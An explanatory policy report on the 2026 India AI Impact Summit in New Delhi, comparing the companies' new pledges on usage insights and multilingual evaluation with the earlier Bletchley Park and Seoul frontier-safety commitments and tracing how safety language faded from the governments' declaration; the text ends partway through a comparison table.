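# AI companies at the 2026 India AI Impact Summit: who took part, what they promised, and what became of earlier safety commitments

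## The summit series and what companies had promised before New Delhi

The India AI Impact Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) that the Indian government hosted in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. Heads of state, ministers, researchers and the chief executives of large technology companies attended. Some accounts give 21 February as the last day because the accompanying exhibition, the India AI Impact Expo, stayed open until then. Officials extended the exhibition by a day because of the response from exhibitors and visitors, according to News On AIR's *Govt extends India AI Impact Expo to Feb 21* (2026). The summit was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) notes that it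 was also the first to take place in the Global South. The Global South refers to lower- and middle-income countries, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and India claimed to speak for them at the summit.

The first two summits dealt mainly with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and with the severe harms such models might cause, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or escaping human control. Around the time of those meetings, developers made frontier-risk commitments, which are promises to assess, limit or report severe risks from their most capable models. India instead prioritized development, inclusion and the spread of AI use across countries, sectors and households (diffusion). Much of the discussion in New Delhi was also about sovereign AI, a country's ability to run AI on infrastructure or models it controls, though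 governments and firms disagree on how much control this requires.

Thirteen developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (the New Delhi commitments), a set of two voluntary pledges. One is to publish usage insights, which are anonymised and aggregated statistics on how people and firms use an AI system. The other is to strengthen contextual evaluation, which means testing whether a model works in a particular language, culture or practical use. Neither pledge deals with severe risks, so the main question about the companies' part in the summit is whether their earlier promises survived, in New Delhi or elsewhere.

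### How a summit produces its texts

Governments and companies put their names to different documents at these meetings. Governments negotiate a declaration, mostly through drafts that officials exchange beforehand, and leaders or ministers then endorse it. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft of the New Delhi text that went to member states' delegations on 10 February, nine days before the leaders met. It already opened with the Sanskrit motto about welfare for all that heads the final version. The Austrian Parliament's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) is an agenda item for the 18 February meeting of member states' permanent representatives, on approving the text as a "non-binding instrument". India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers of the final New Delhi Declaration,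 none of them companies: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Early press reports gave 88.

Companies sign a voluntary text separate from the governments' own documents, and the host government collects their agreement and announces it. In New Delhi, the minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, did this at the opening ceremony on 19 February, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). The British and South Korean governments had done the same on the first day in Seoul. Ten countries and the European Union also agreed the Seoul Declaration there (text in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). A day later, ministers from 27 nations and the EU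 issued a statement on criteria for judging severe risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*.

Companies are not parties to the summit declarations, so a declaration that omits severe risks does not change what companies promised earlier. A company's pledge also does not oblige any government to check whether the company keeps it.

### Bletchley Park: testing before release

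The earliest promise in the series concerned outside testing of AI models before their public release. On 2 November 2023, ten governments and the EU met nine companies at Bletchley Park: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google (with its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind), Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, complained that until then only developers had tested the safety of new models, and said nobody should rely on them to "mark their own homework". *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, a UK government press release of the same day, said the governments and companies had agreed on a plan that gave governments a role in testing models before and after release. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do its share of the work.

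The chair's statement from the session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is more cautious. Participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests. They acknowledged that developers are responsible for devising and conducting safety testing, and governments acknowledged a growing role in seeing that external evaluations take place. All of them expressed a "shared ambition" to put this into practice, but no company promised to hand over a particular model by a particular date. China's vice minister of science and technology had signed the governments' Bletchley Declaration the day before, but, as Rappler reported, China did not sign the agreement on testing.

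By late April 2024, three of the four major developers that had agreed to open their systems to the British institute had not yet provided pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. It is hard to call the delay a breach because the chair's statement was so loosely worded. But the delay supports what Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said at Bletchley Park, that voluntary commitments would not be meaningful without more accountability.

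### Seoul: thresholds and a promise to stop

Six months later, on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that companies had agreed to a more specific set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* listed sixteen signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

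On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the British government updated the list of signatories. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records only that organisations were added, but MLex (2025) named them as the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. That made twenty signatories, three of them Chinese. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose free app had just caused Nvidia's share price to fall, was not among the four, and no Indian company is on the list.

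The text groups the signatories' duties under three outcomes. The summary below condenses the eight numbered paragraphs in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy from an archive of AI policy documents.

| Outcome | Paragraph | What each signatory undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify, assess and manage risks | I | Assess risks across the AI life cycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
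| | II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close a model comes to them |
| | III | Explain how it will identify and apply mitigations, including security for unreleased model weights |
| | IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold; in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all |
| | V | Keep investing in its ability to do the above |
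| 2. Accountability | VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources, and keep its internal governance under review |
| 3. Transparency | VII | Report publicly on implementation, with exceptions for security and for sensitive commercial information, and share more with trusted actors such as its home government |
| | VIII | Explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its adherence |

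(Model weights are the numbers that a developer arrives at by training a model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.)

Each company also promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France, to show how it had met its other commitments. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them.

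Paragraphs I to IV set out a sequence. Suppose a developer decides that releasing a model that could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon would be intolerable. It must explain how it arrived at that threshold, then test its models during development to see how close they come to it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer applies mitigations, such as training the model to refuse such requests, filtering what users can ask, or guarding the weights more closely. It then assesses the remaining risk. If that risk is below the threshold, work can continue. If no available mitigation brings it below the threshold, the company has promised not to release the model or develop it further, even in-house.

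The commitments leave nearly every judgement to the company, which sets the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. Governments and independent evaluators may contribute, but mostly "as appropriate". The text provides for no monitoring body or penalty. In the UK government release, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety that grew out of Bletchley Park, welcomed the commitments but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

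The case in favour is that publication makes it easier for outsiders to criticise a company that does not stop where it said it would. The signatories accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, said at the time that he expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

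Two other passages in the text make it harder to judge later whether a company kept its word. In the first, the companies reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", provided they explained the changes in public. A developer that weakens its framework and gives reasons can therefore say that it is acting within the commitments. It is less clear whether a company could use this clause to drop the promise to stop. The clause covers all of paragraphs I-VIII, but a company that removed the stopping point altogether would have little of paragraph IV left to implement. The second passage defines frontier AI, and it limits the duties to models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A signatory whose models have fallen behind could argue that it has nothing to report.

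The duty to publish a framework added little for some firms because they were already doing so. Several had begun publishing such policies in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, responded to the Seoul announcement by pointing to the framework her company had adopted the year before. Companies that had no such policy in May 2024 took on a new obligation, due in nine months, and not all of them met it. In December 2025 METR counted published policies from twelve of the twenty signatories.

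### Paris: a wider agenda

The deadline for companies to publish their frameworks fell at the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, but France and India, its co-chairs, had a broader programme. The summit's statement, which Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, lists access to AI, innovation, jobs, energy use and international cooperation among its priorities and announces a platform for public-interest AI. Safety has one short paragraph, in which the participants "commend" the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The statement does not record which companies had published their frameworks, and it adds no new duty on severe risks. The same sentence about the commitments appears in the draft that EU delegations received on 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence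 for People and the Planet* (2025), so the wording was not a last-minute compromise. Fifty-eight countries signed, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, as The Tribune reported. Most of the Seoul signatories were based in the United States, and the United Kingdom had helped to recruit them. The British government said that the text did not go far enough on global governance and national security, while the American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his Paris speech.

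### Carried forward, faded or changed form

By the time of the New Delhi summit, the Seoul text was 21 months old and still the most detailed set of frontier-risk commitments the series had produced. This report gives each duty in the Seoul text one of three verdicts. A duty was *carried forward* if companies or governments restated it, or reported on it, in New Delhi. It *faded* if companies dropped it or no longer honour it. It *changed form* if it persists in another instrument, such as a law or a company's own safety framework, or if another kind of promise replaced it.

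That last verdict needs some care, because keeping a commitment in a new form and replacing it with a different one have very different consequences. If lawmakers turn a voluntary duty to assess severe risks into a legal one, the duty probably becomes stronger. If developers stop promising to test their models for dangerous capabilities and instead promise to test them in more languages, the new commitment may be useful, but it doesn't address the same risk.

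A company can also fulfil a duty that goes unmentioned at a summit. A developer could have said nothing about thresholds in New Delhi while its staff were testing an unreleased model against the thresholds in its own framework that same week. Silence at the summit rules out the verdict "carried forward", but only evidence of conduct, such as a framework that a company weakened or never published, can show that a duty faded. Similarly, an executive can praise the Seoul commitments from a stage whether or not the company has kept them. The twenty companies that signed the same eight paragraphs had very different resources and models, so there is no reason to expect one verdict to fit them all.

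## What the governments' texts say about development, inclusion and safety

In Paris, governments had at least noted the promises that companies made in Seoul. The New Delhi Declaration gave them another chance to restate those promises or ask companies for something new. It has a preamble, seven parts and a conclusion, all in under a thousand words. In most of the parts, the endorsing governments describe a benefit they expect from AI and then "recognize" or "take note of" a voluntary scheme that officials had prepared before the summit. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. The governments come closest to a promise in the final paragraph, where they "remain committed" to advancing their shared aspirations.

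### Three themes and seven working groups

India arranged the summit around three themes, which it called sutras. The Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a government explainer dated 8 February, defines each one. "People" means AI that safeguards rights, improves access to services and spreads its benefits fairly. "Planet" means energy-efficient systems, responsible use of resources and AI that supports climate action. "Progress" means innovation, productivity and economic growth.

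Seven working groups, which India called chakras, were meant to turn these themes into proposals. India chaired every group alongside foreign co-chairs, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. The Indian government said over 100 countries took part. The table below lists each group's focus, as described in the explainer, and the output mentioned in the declaration.

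| Working group | Focus | Output in the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Human Capital | Fair access to AI skills; helping workers change jobs | Guiding principles for reskilling; a playbook on workforce development |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | AI that is inclusive by design and represents diverse communities | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Transparency, accountability and shared safeguards | The Trusted AI Commons; a guidance note |
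| Science | Scientific collaboration using AI | An international network of AI-for-science institutions |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Sustainable, resource-efficient systems | Guiding principles on efficient AI; a playbook on infrastructure |
| Democratizing AI Resources | Fair access to the resources needed to build AI | The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| AI for Economic Development and Social Good | Productivity and inclusive development | The Global AI Impact Commons |

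The agenda was partly a response to the earlier summits. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, argued in *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) that recent high-level AI events had contributed to a governance framework that marginalises many of those countries' priorities. In an op-ed covered in The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes 'democratic diffusion' of technology*, two officials working on the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme, wrote that wider access to computing power, data and ways of deploying AI could turn developing nations from "AI takers" into "AI makers". It is reasonable for a government whose citizens lack affordable internet access to put access first, because it has more immediate use for cheap computing than for a say in how an American laboratory sets its risk thresholds.

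### What the voluntary outputs ask of companies

As the declaration describes them, none of these outputs imposes a duty on a company. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is a non-binding framework for promoting access to "foundational AI resources" and supporting locally relevant innovation. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from a think tank in Kochi, reports that 22 countries endorsed it, while *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the research centre Carnegie India, gives 25 countries and international organisations. Whether access widens will depend a good deal on the prices and terms that cloud providers and model developers set, which the declaration's sentence on the charter does not mention.

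The Global AI Impact Commons is a repository of AI projects that have produced measurable benefits. Each entry lists, in a standard format, the project's outcomes, its partners and the money, staff and technology it needed. One entry covers Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms. According to the entry, the tool succeeded partly because it needs modest resources and operates in a common-law system. African countries with similar courts are therefore a natural place to try it, and pilots there have begun. The organisations behind such tools supply information and get some publicity in return.

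Carnegie India advised the working group that created this repository and contributed to it, so its favourable essay is not independent. Carnegie India does acknowledge that the collection could go out of date without permanent funding and staff, and it recommends adding failed projects. That recommendation seems especially important because a health ministry that reads only about successes cannot estimate how often similar projects fail.

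The skilling principles, which 24 countries endorsed according to CPPR, are for governments that have to retrain workers and officials. The efficiency principles are more relevant to companies. Adarsh Ranjan writes in an essay in the collection by Singh and colleagues that they promote "resource-conscious" systems and support the development of metrics for energy and water use. He estimates that an Indian data centre consumes 25.5 million litres of water per megawatt each year, which would come to 25.5 billion litres for a one-gigawatt site. The operator could ignore the principles without penalty. India's 2023 guidelines on green data centres are advisory, and its rules on environmental impact assessment do not explicitly cover data centres.

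### Counting references to safety

Tejas Bharadwaj, in another of the essays by Singh and colleagues, counted the references to AI safety in the declarations of all four summits:

| Summit | References to AI safety |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 15 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 |

The last figure is correct. The words "safety", "safe" and "risk" do not appear in the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs. The other three figures are probably best treated as approximate, because Bharadwaj's table contains errors elsewhere. For example, it puts the number of countries that endorsed the Seoul Declaration at nine but lists ten.

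A count like this shows that drafters changed their vocabulary, but it gives equal weight to a duty and a passing mention. The paragraph on safety in the Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, uses the word three times, once in the name of the Bletchley Park meeting. A count of zero can also mislead. "Inclusion" and "inclusive" do not occur in the New Delhi Declaration either, yet several of its passages are about giving more people and countries affordable access to AI, and Nolan described the text as built around inclusive development. To find out whether the declaration leaves out safety in substance, one has to look for passages that address it in other words.

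In the part headed "Secure and Trusted AI", the governments describe "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" as the foundation of public trust and of AI's benefits. They also say that "security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, and the adoption of technical solutions" are important, as are policies that leave room for innovation and serve the public interest.

This is the only sentence in the declaration that mentions industry. It does not name any of the measures or define security, which could mean protecting an AI system from hackers, preventing people from using it to attack others, or both. Under this wording, a company could count either the Seoul commitments or a much weaker internal policy as its voluntary measure. The declaration addresses inclusion without using the word, but it does not address severe risk at all. It contains nothing on dangerous capabilities, testing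 before release, risk thresholds or loss of human control. Governments did not carry the Seoul commitments forward in this text, but that does not show whether individual companies were still keeping them.

Officials had settled the wording before the leaders arrived. The revised draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February has the same security clause and no mention of safety. The final version differs from it in little more than spelling, punctuation and the list of endorsers. An earlier draft may have had more on safety.

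Two name changes also suggest that someone avoided the word deliberately. Two days before the date of that draft, the Indian government's explainer still called the working group "Safe and Trusted AI", but the matching part of the draft is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". In 2025, the Indian IT ministry was promoting the group's main project as an "AI Safety Commons for the Global South", according to New Kerala's *India's AI Safety Push*, but the declaration calls it the Trusted AI Commons.

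It is less clear who wanted these changes. The new wording was closer to the language of Britain and the United States, the two governments that had refused to sign in Paris. As Bharadwaj notes, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and in June 2025 the United States turned its own safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But no document links either government to the edits in New Delhi, and India had its own reasons to prefer a different emphasis.

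### Safety work outside the declaration

Most of the summit's official work on safety came from the Safe and Trusted AI working group. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired it, with Brazil and Japan as co-chairs. He discussed the group's results on a Carnegie India podcast four months after the summit (Singh and Ravindran, 2026, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*). Ravindran corrected his interviewer, saying that only countries and international organisations had taken part in the group, not companies.

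The Trusted AI Commons is the more practical of the group's two outputs. CPPR describes it as an open repository of evaluation tools, benchmarks, audit instruments and methods for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. India is to host a small secretariat, and an informal steering group is to meet twice a year. Twenty-two countries and UNICEF endorsed the plan. The countries include Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the United Kingdom, but not the United States.

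Such a repository could be useful to a government that buys AI systems and cannot afford to develop its own tests. CPPR gives the example of officials in Nigeria or Tanzania checking whether a product treats people fairly. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries, promised in its *Summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs* (2026) to contribute to the repository. Ravindran said that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had also supported the idea. The plan creates no compliance duties or liability, so supporting it committed the companies to little.

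Ravindran said in June that the project had not received enough funding to develop tools itself, so it would begin by collecting other people's, and that an announcement of the repository was still to come. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit* argues that technical tools are too narrow a remedy without legal and institutional reform. Even with more funding, tests that a buyer runs on a finished product cannot replace those that a developer runs during training to find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The Seoul commitments were largely about tests by developers.

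The group's second output, a guidance note, lists the issues that any national AI policy should address. Twenty-two countries endorsed it. Ravindran said the note is not prescriptive because almost none of those countries would have supported it otherwise.

He rejected the criticism that India had sidelined safety, and estimated that more than 60 per cent of the summit's events dealt with safety or related matters. His category was very broad and included access, cross-border collaboration and job displacement. The estimate may well be right on those terms, but it is little guide to how much time participants spent on severe risks from frontier models.

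Ravindran's better argument is that in countries where AI could improve basic health care and education, it would be wrong to open the conversation with a tiny probability of human extinction. That is a good reason to put development first on the agenda, but it does not explain why the declaration could not also have included a sentence on severe risks, or at least noted the Seoul commitments as the Paris statement did. A cyberattack or an engineered disease would not stay within the borders of the countries that build the models. In the same interview, Ravindran said AI systems' growing ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities on their own was alarming for anyone who was complacent, and that India has to rely on other countries' models to defend itself.

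The main scientific account of severe risks was the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, which came from outside the summit's working groups. Yoshua Bengio leads this review of the evidence, which appeared shortly before the New Delhi summit without the backing of the United States. Governments did not mention it in the declaration, although it grew out of the summit series. The report had a mixed reception even among the summit's safety specialists. Ravindran recommended it to listeners, but he preferred the previous edition and said he disagreed with much of the current one.

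### Who endorsed the declaration

The number of endorsers rose in stages after the summit, which explains most of the conflicting published figures. On 21 February, the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced 88 (86 countries and two international organisations), according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February. The foreign ministry's final list has 92 names. An earlier copy, the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has 89 and lacks Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala, so Colombia was probably the last to join.

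The total of 92 therefore consists of 90 countries and the two organisations. Bharadwaj's table gives 92 countries plus the two organisations, but that would make 94 endorsers, which is inconsistent with the ministry's numbered list.

All 27 EU member states endorsed the declaration, as did China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran. The United States and the United Kingdom also endorsed it, a year after refusing to sign the one in Paris. Only twelve African countries endorsed it, and neither Nigeria nor South Africa was among them, though Nigeria endorsed the Trusted AI Commons. This limits how far the text can be said to represent the Global South, but it still has by far the most endorsements of any declaration in the summit series.

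On one reading, India achieved a wider consensus than any earlier host. Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) welcomes the fact that the United States, China, the EU, India, the United Kingdom and Russia endorsed the same text at a time of wars and trade tensions. It also approves of the emphasis on diffusion, arguing that the long-term economic gains from a general-purpose technology come from its spread. Singh and colleagues add that India showed a country outside the small group of leading AI powers could set the terms of the discussion.

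Critics think so many governments agreed to the declaration because it requires so little of them. *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means* (Chandrasekhar and Ávila, 2026) calls the declaration's support for shared digital resources symbolic at best. It compares this support with recent trade agreements, including one between the United States and India, in which governments accepted firm obligations to change their policies and laws for the benefit of commercial digital services.

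The endorsement figures mostly support the critics. The declaration has 92 endorsers, while the working groups' more specific documents, also voluntary, have between 20 and 25 each. The United States endorsed the declaration but stayed out of the Trusted AI Commons and rejected global governance of AI in a speech at the summit, so its delegation presumably did not regard the declaration as global governance. Britain's endorsement is harder to explain from the text, because Britain had complained that the Paris statement was too weak on national security, and the New Delhi Declaration acknowledges only that security is important.

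The major powers have agreed on a text about severe risks before. The United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which was largely about such risks. By 2026 some governments had changed their position, above all the United States. Switzerland, which is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, could try to restore the subject, but it may have to accept fewer endorsers.

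## The pledges companies signed, compared with those of Seoul

The companies made their promises in a separate text, which Ashwini Vaishnaw announced two days before the governments' declaration came out. Executives from large technology companies joined Prime Minister Narendra Modi on stage to formalise the promises, according to Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*.

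Vaishnaw described two commitments. The first is "advancing understanding of real-world AI usage through anonymised and aggregated insights", as quoted in Rediff's *AI Impact Commitments in New Delhi*, to inform policy on jobs, skills and economic change. The second is "strengthening multilingual and contextual evaluations of AI systems", so that AI works across languages, cultures and practical uses, especially in the Global South. *The Big Picture* (2026), a briefing published the following week by the consultancy The Asia Group, gives a fuller summary that includes a deadline and a way of reporting progress.

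Summaries like these can omit qualifications such as "where appropriate", so the pledges may be weaker than they sound. They are unlikely to be much stronger, because the minister would almost certainly have announced any promise to stop work on a dangerous model.

### Who signed

Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories. The Asia Group has the longest list of names, with eleven: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and four Indian developers, BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Sarvam AI and Soket AI. Neither source names the other two. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists nine of the eleven, leaving out Amazon and Cohere. Rediff's report calls BharatGen "Bharatjan" and Gnani.ai "Yani".

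The table compares these eleven companies with the twenty that had signed the Seoul commitments by February 2025.

| Signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| Both Seoul and New Delhi | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| New Delhi only | BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Sarvam AI, Soket AI |
| Seoul, and not among the eleven named in New Delhi | 01.AI, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Naver, Nvidia, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai |

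Between seven and nine companies have signed both texts, depending on whether the two unnamed signatories are in the bottom row. At least eleven of the twenty Seoul signatories did not sign in New Delhi.

Those absences do not show that the companies refused to sign, because the accounts of the announcement do not record which companies the Indian government approached or whether any declined. Several companies in the bottom row were also active at the summit. Nolan reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave a keynote speech, and The Asia Group lists a plan by G42 and its partners to build a supercomputer in India. Nvidia may be absent because it mostly sells chips, and so probably has less to publish about how people use AI models than a company with a popular chatbot. The absence of the Chinese signatories fits the low Chinese turnout described in DGA Group's *AI Impact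 Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026).

The word "frontier" in the title covers a wider range of companies than it did in Seoul, where the commitments were limited to the most advanced models. At the summit, Sarvam, which DGA Group calls India's leading model developer, launched a 105-billion-parameter model that supports 22 Indian languages. DGA Group says the company intends to build frontier models that rival those of global competitors, which implies it has not done so yet. The other three Indian signatories would probably also fall outside the Seoul definition.

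The wider membership makes sense for these pledges, because a developer that specialises in Indian languages has more to contribute to testing in those languages than most frontier laboratories do. The wider membership also means that a company's signature in New Delhi is little indication of whether its models could cause severe harm.

### Publishing usage insights

Under the usage pledge, each company promises to develop better measures of how AI is spreading through the world economy and to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on adoption. According to The Asia Group, the deadline is the next AI summit, in Geneva in 2027.

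A company with a chatbot might sample a million conversations, remove names and other identifying details, and use software to sort the conversations by task. If 60,000 of them are about bookkeeping, the company reports that bookkeeping makes up 6 per cent of use. It can repeat this every few months and break the results down by country or by the occupations that normally perform each task.

Such figures could be useful to a labour ministry because AI companies have detailed records of what people ask their systems to do, and no statistical agency has anything comparable. If the share of requests about bookkeeping doubled within a year in one country, its government would have reason to review its training courses for accounting clerks before any change appeared in the employment figures.

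The same figures would not show whether any clerk had lost a job. A rise in bookkeeping conversations could come from clerks working faster, shopkeepers who no longer pay a clerk, or students preparing for an exam. To tell these apart, researchers would need to combine the usage data with surveys or payroll records, and no account of the pledge mentions a promise to help.

Each company also appears largely free to decide what to count. It could cover its consumer app and leave out the businesses that connect to its models directly, although business customers may matter more for employment. It could also choose categories too broad to reveal much. Nobody reports that the signatories agreed on a common method, and without one a government could not add up or compare their figures.

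Developers also can't see some of the use of their models. Cohere's research arm launched open-weight models for more than 70 languages, designed to run on local devices, according to The Asia Group. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, which leaves the developer with no conversations to count. This could leave a serious gap in usage data from poorer countries, where cheap models that work without a good internet connection may be especially attractive.

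Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published something by the time of the Geneva summit, but checking its figures will be much harder. Only the company has the underlying records, and the anonymisation that protects users also prevents others from repeating the analysis. Researchers could compare the figures with independent surveys of workers, but if the two disagreed, they would not know which was wrong. No account mentions a penalty for publishing late or not at all. Several Seoul signatories missed their deadline for safety frameworks without any formal consequence.

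### Testing across languages and cultures

The evaluation pledge responds to a well-known weakness of language models, which is that they work less well in most other languages than in English. They learn mainly from text, and most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have far less of it online than English does. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) explains why the tests for this weakness are also poor. It cites a Microsoft Research survey that found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. The paper's four authors work on digital rights and technology policy, and their organisations held a meeting on the subject at the summit.

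Translating an English test does not solve the problem. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in most Western countries, so medical questions written for Western patients may contain little about it. A model can score well on an Indian-language translation of those questions without being tested on what Indian patients are likely to ask. Bhatia and colleagues therefore want tests for a specific use in a specific place. For instance, before a clinic in the Philippines uses a model to give reproductive health advice, testers should try questions on that subject in Tagalog that take local customs and obstacles to care into account.

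They point to Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project developed with India's community health workers. The health workers knew which words people use for their symptoms and how long an answer they want. An engineer translating from English would have had to guess both.

It is unclear how much of this the signatories have promised to do. Vaishnaw's announcement uses the word "strengthening", but no account gives a baseline, a list of languages or a minimum score. A company could truthfully say it had strengthened its evaluations after translating one more English benchmark into Hindi. The Sunday Guardian reports that companies will collaborate on the work, which includes developing flexible tools and benchmarks. This suggests that there is no standard test for every company to run. The Asia Group gives a deadline only for the usage insights,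 so the language testing may not have one.

Some freedom over methods is reasonable. Legal advice in Tamil and speech recognition in Bhojpuri need different tests, and a single benchmark would soon lose its value if every developer trained its models to do well on it. But a company that can choose its test after seeing how its model performs can pick one that flatters the model. Publishing the test and the results would reduce that risk, but no summary of the pledge mentions a duty to do so. Bhatia and colleagues ask for regular publication of detailed results even where companies do the testing themselves.

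A promise to test is also weaker than a promise to improve. Vaishnaw said the aim was to ensure that AI works effectively across languages, but a developer could find that its model gives bad medical advice in Odia, record the result and release the model anyway. Bhatia and colleagues say that companies should also add training data in neglected languages and consider smaller models for groups of related languages. An essay in the collection by Singh and colleagues starts even earlier, with who produces and digitises text in a language and who takes part in collecting the data. Someone would still have to fund this work after an evaluation showed that a language had been neglected.

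Outsiders can check this pledge without the company's records, which they would need to check the one on usage. A university in Nairobi with access to a public model can write its own questions in Swahili, have local experts mark the answers, and publish the score. The score would show whether the model works, which is what users care about, though not whether the company had done its own tests. Bhatia and colleagues argue that companies' current policies discourage such work. They want developers to stop threatening independent researchers with legal action, and they note that some companies' access programmes let the company pick its own evaluators.

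### Reporting on progress

The Asia Group says companies are expected to report progress through established channels, "such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework". The framework grew out of G7 talks that Japan began in 2023, which led to a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, organisations can submit reports at any time, and the OECD publishes them on its website. Its next analytical review will draw on reports received by 1 September 2026.

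Reporting is voluntary, and the questionnaire takes about three to four hours to complete, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD describes the framework as a way to "monitor and support" how developers apply the code, but the monitoring relies on companies' accounts of themselves. According to Brookings, an American think tank, the OECD receives the reports, publishes them and analyses the combined data. These tasks do not include auditing whether a particular answer is true.

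The framework is a slightly odd channel for the New Delhi commitments because its reports, according to Brookings, deal with how an organisation governs its AI work and manages risk. A company that used it to describe its language tests would therefore also have to write about risk management, which neither New Delhi pledge covers. Some of the openness that companies promised in Seoul could survive this way, but because of the G7 code rather than the New Delhi pledges. The Asia Group mentions the framework only as an example, so a signatory could presumably report on its New Delhi pledges in a blog post instead.

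### The two texts side by side

In the table, "none reported" means that neither the minister's announcement nor the published summaries mention such a provision. The Seoul column follows the text in AGORA.

| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | New Delhi commitments, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Severe risks from frontier AI | How people and firms use AI; how well it works across languages and cultures |
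| Risk thresholds | Each company sets its own | None reported |
| Duty to halt | No development or deployment if mitigations cannot keep risk below the threshold | None reported |
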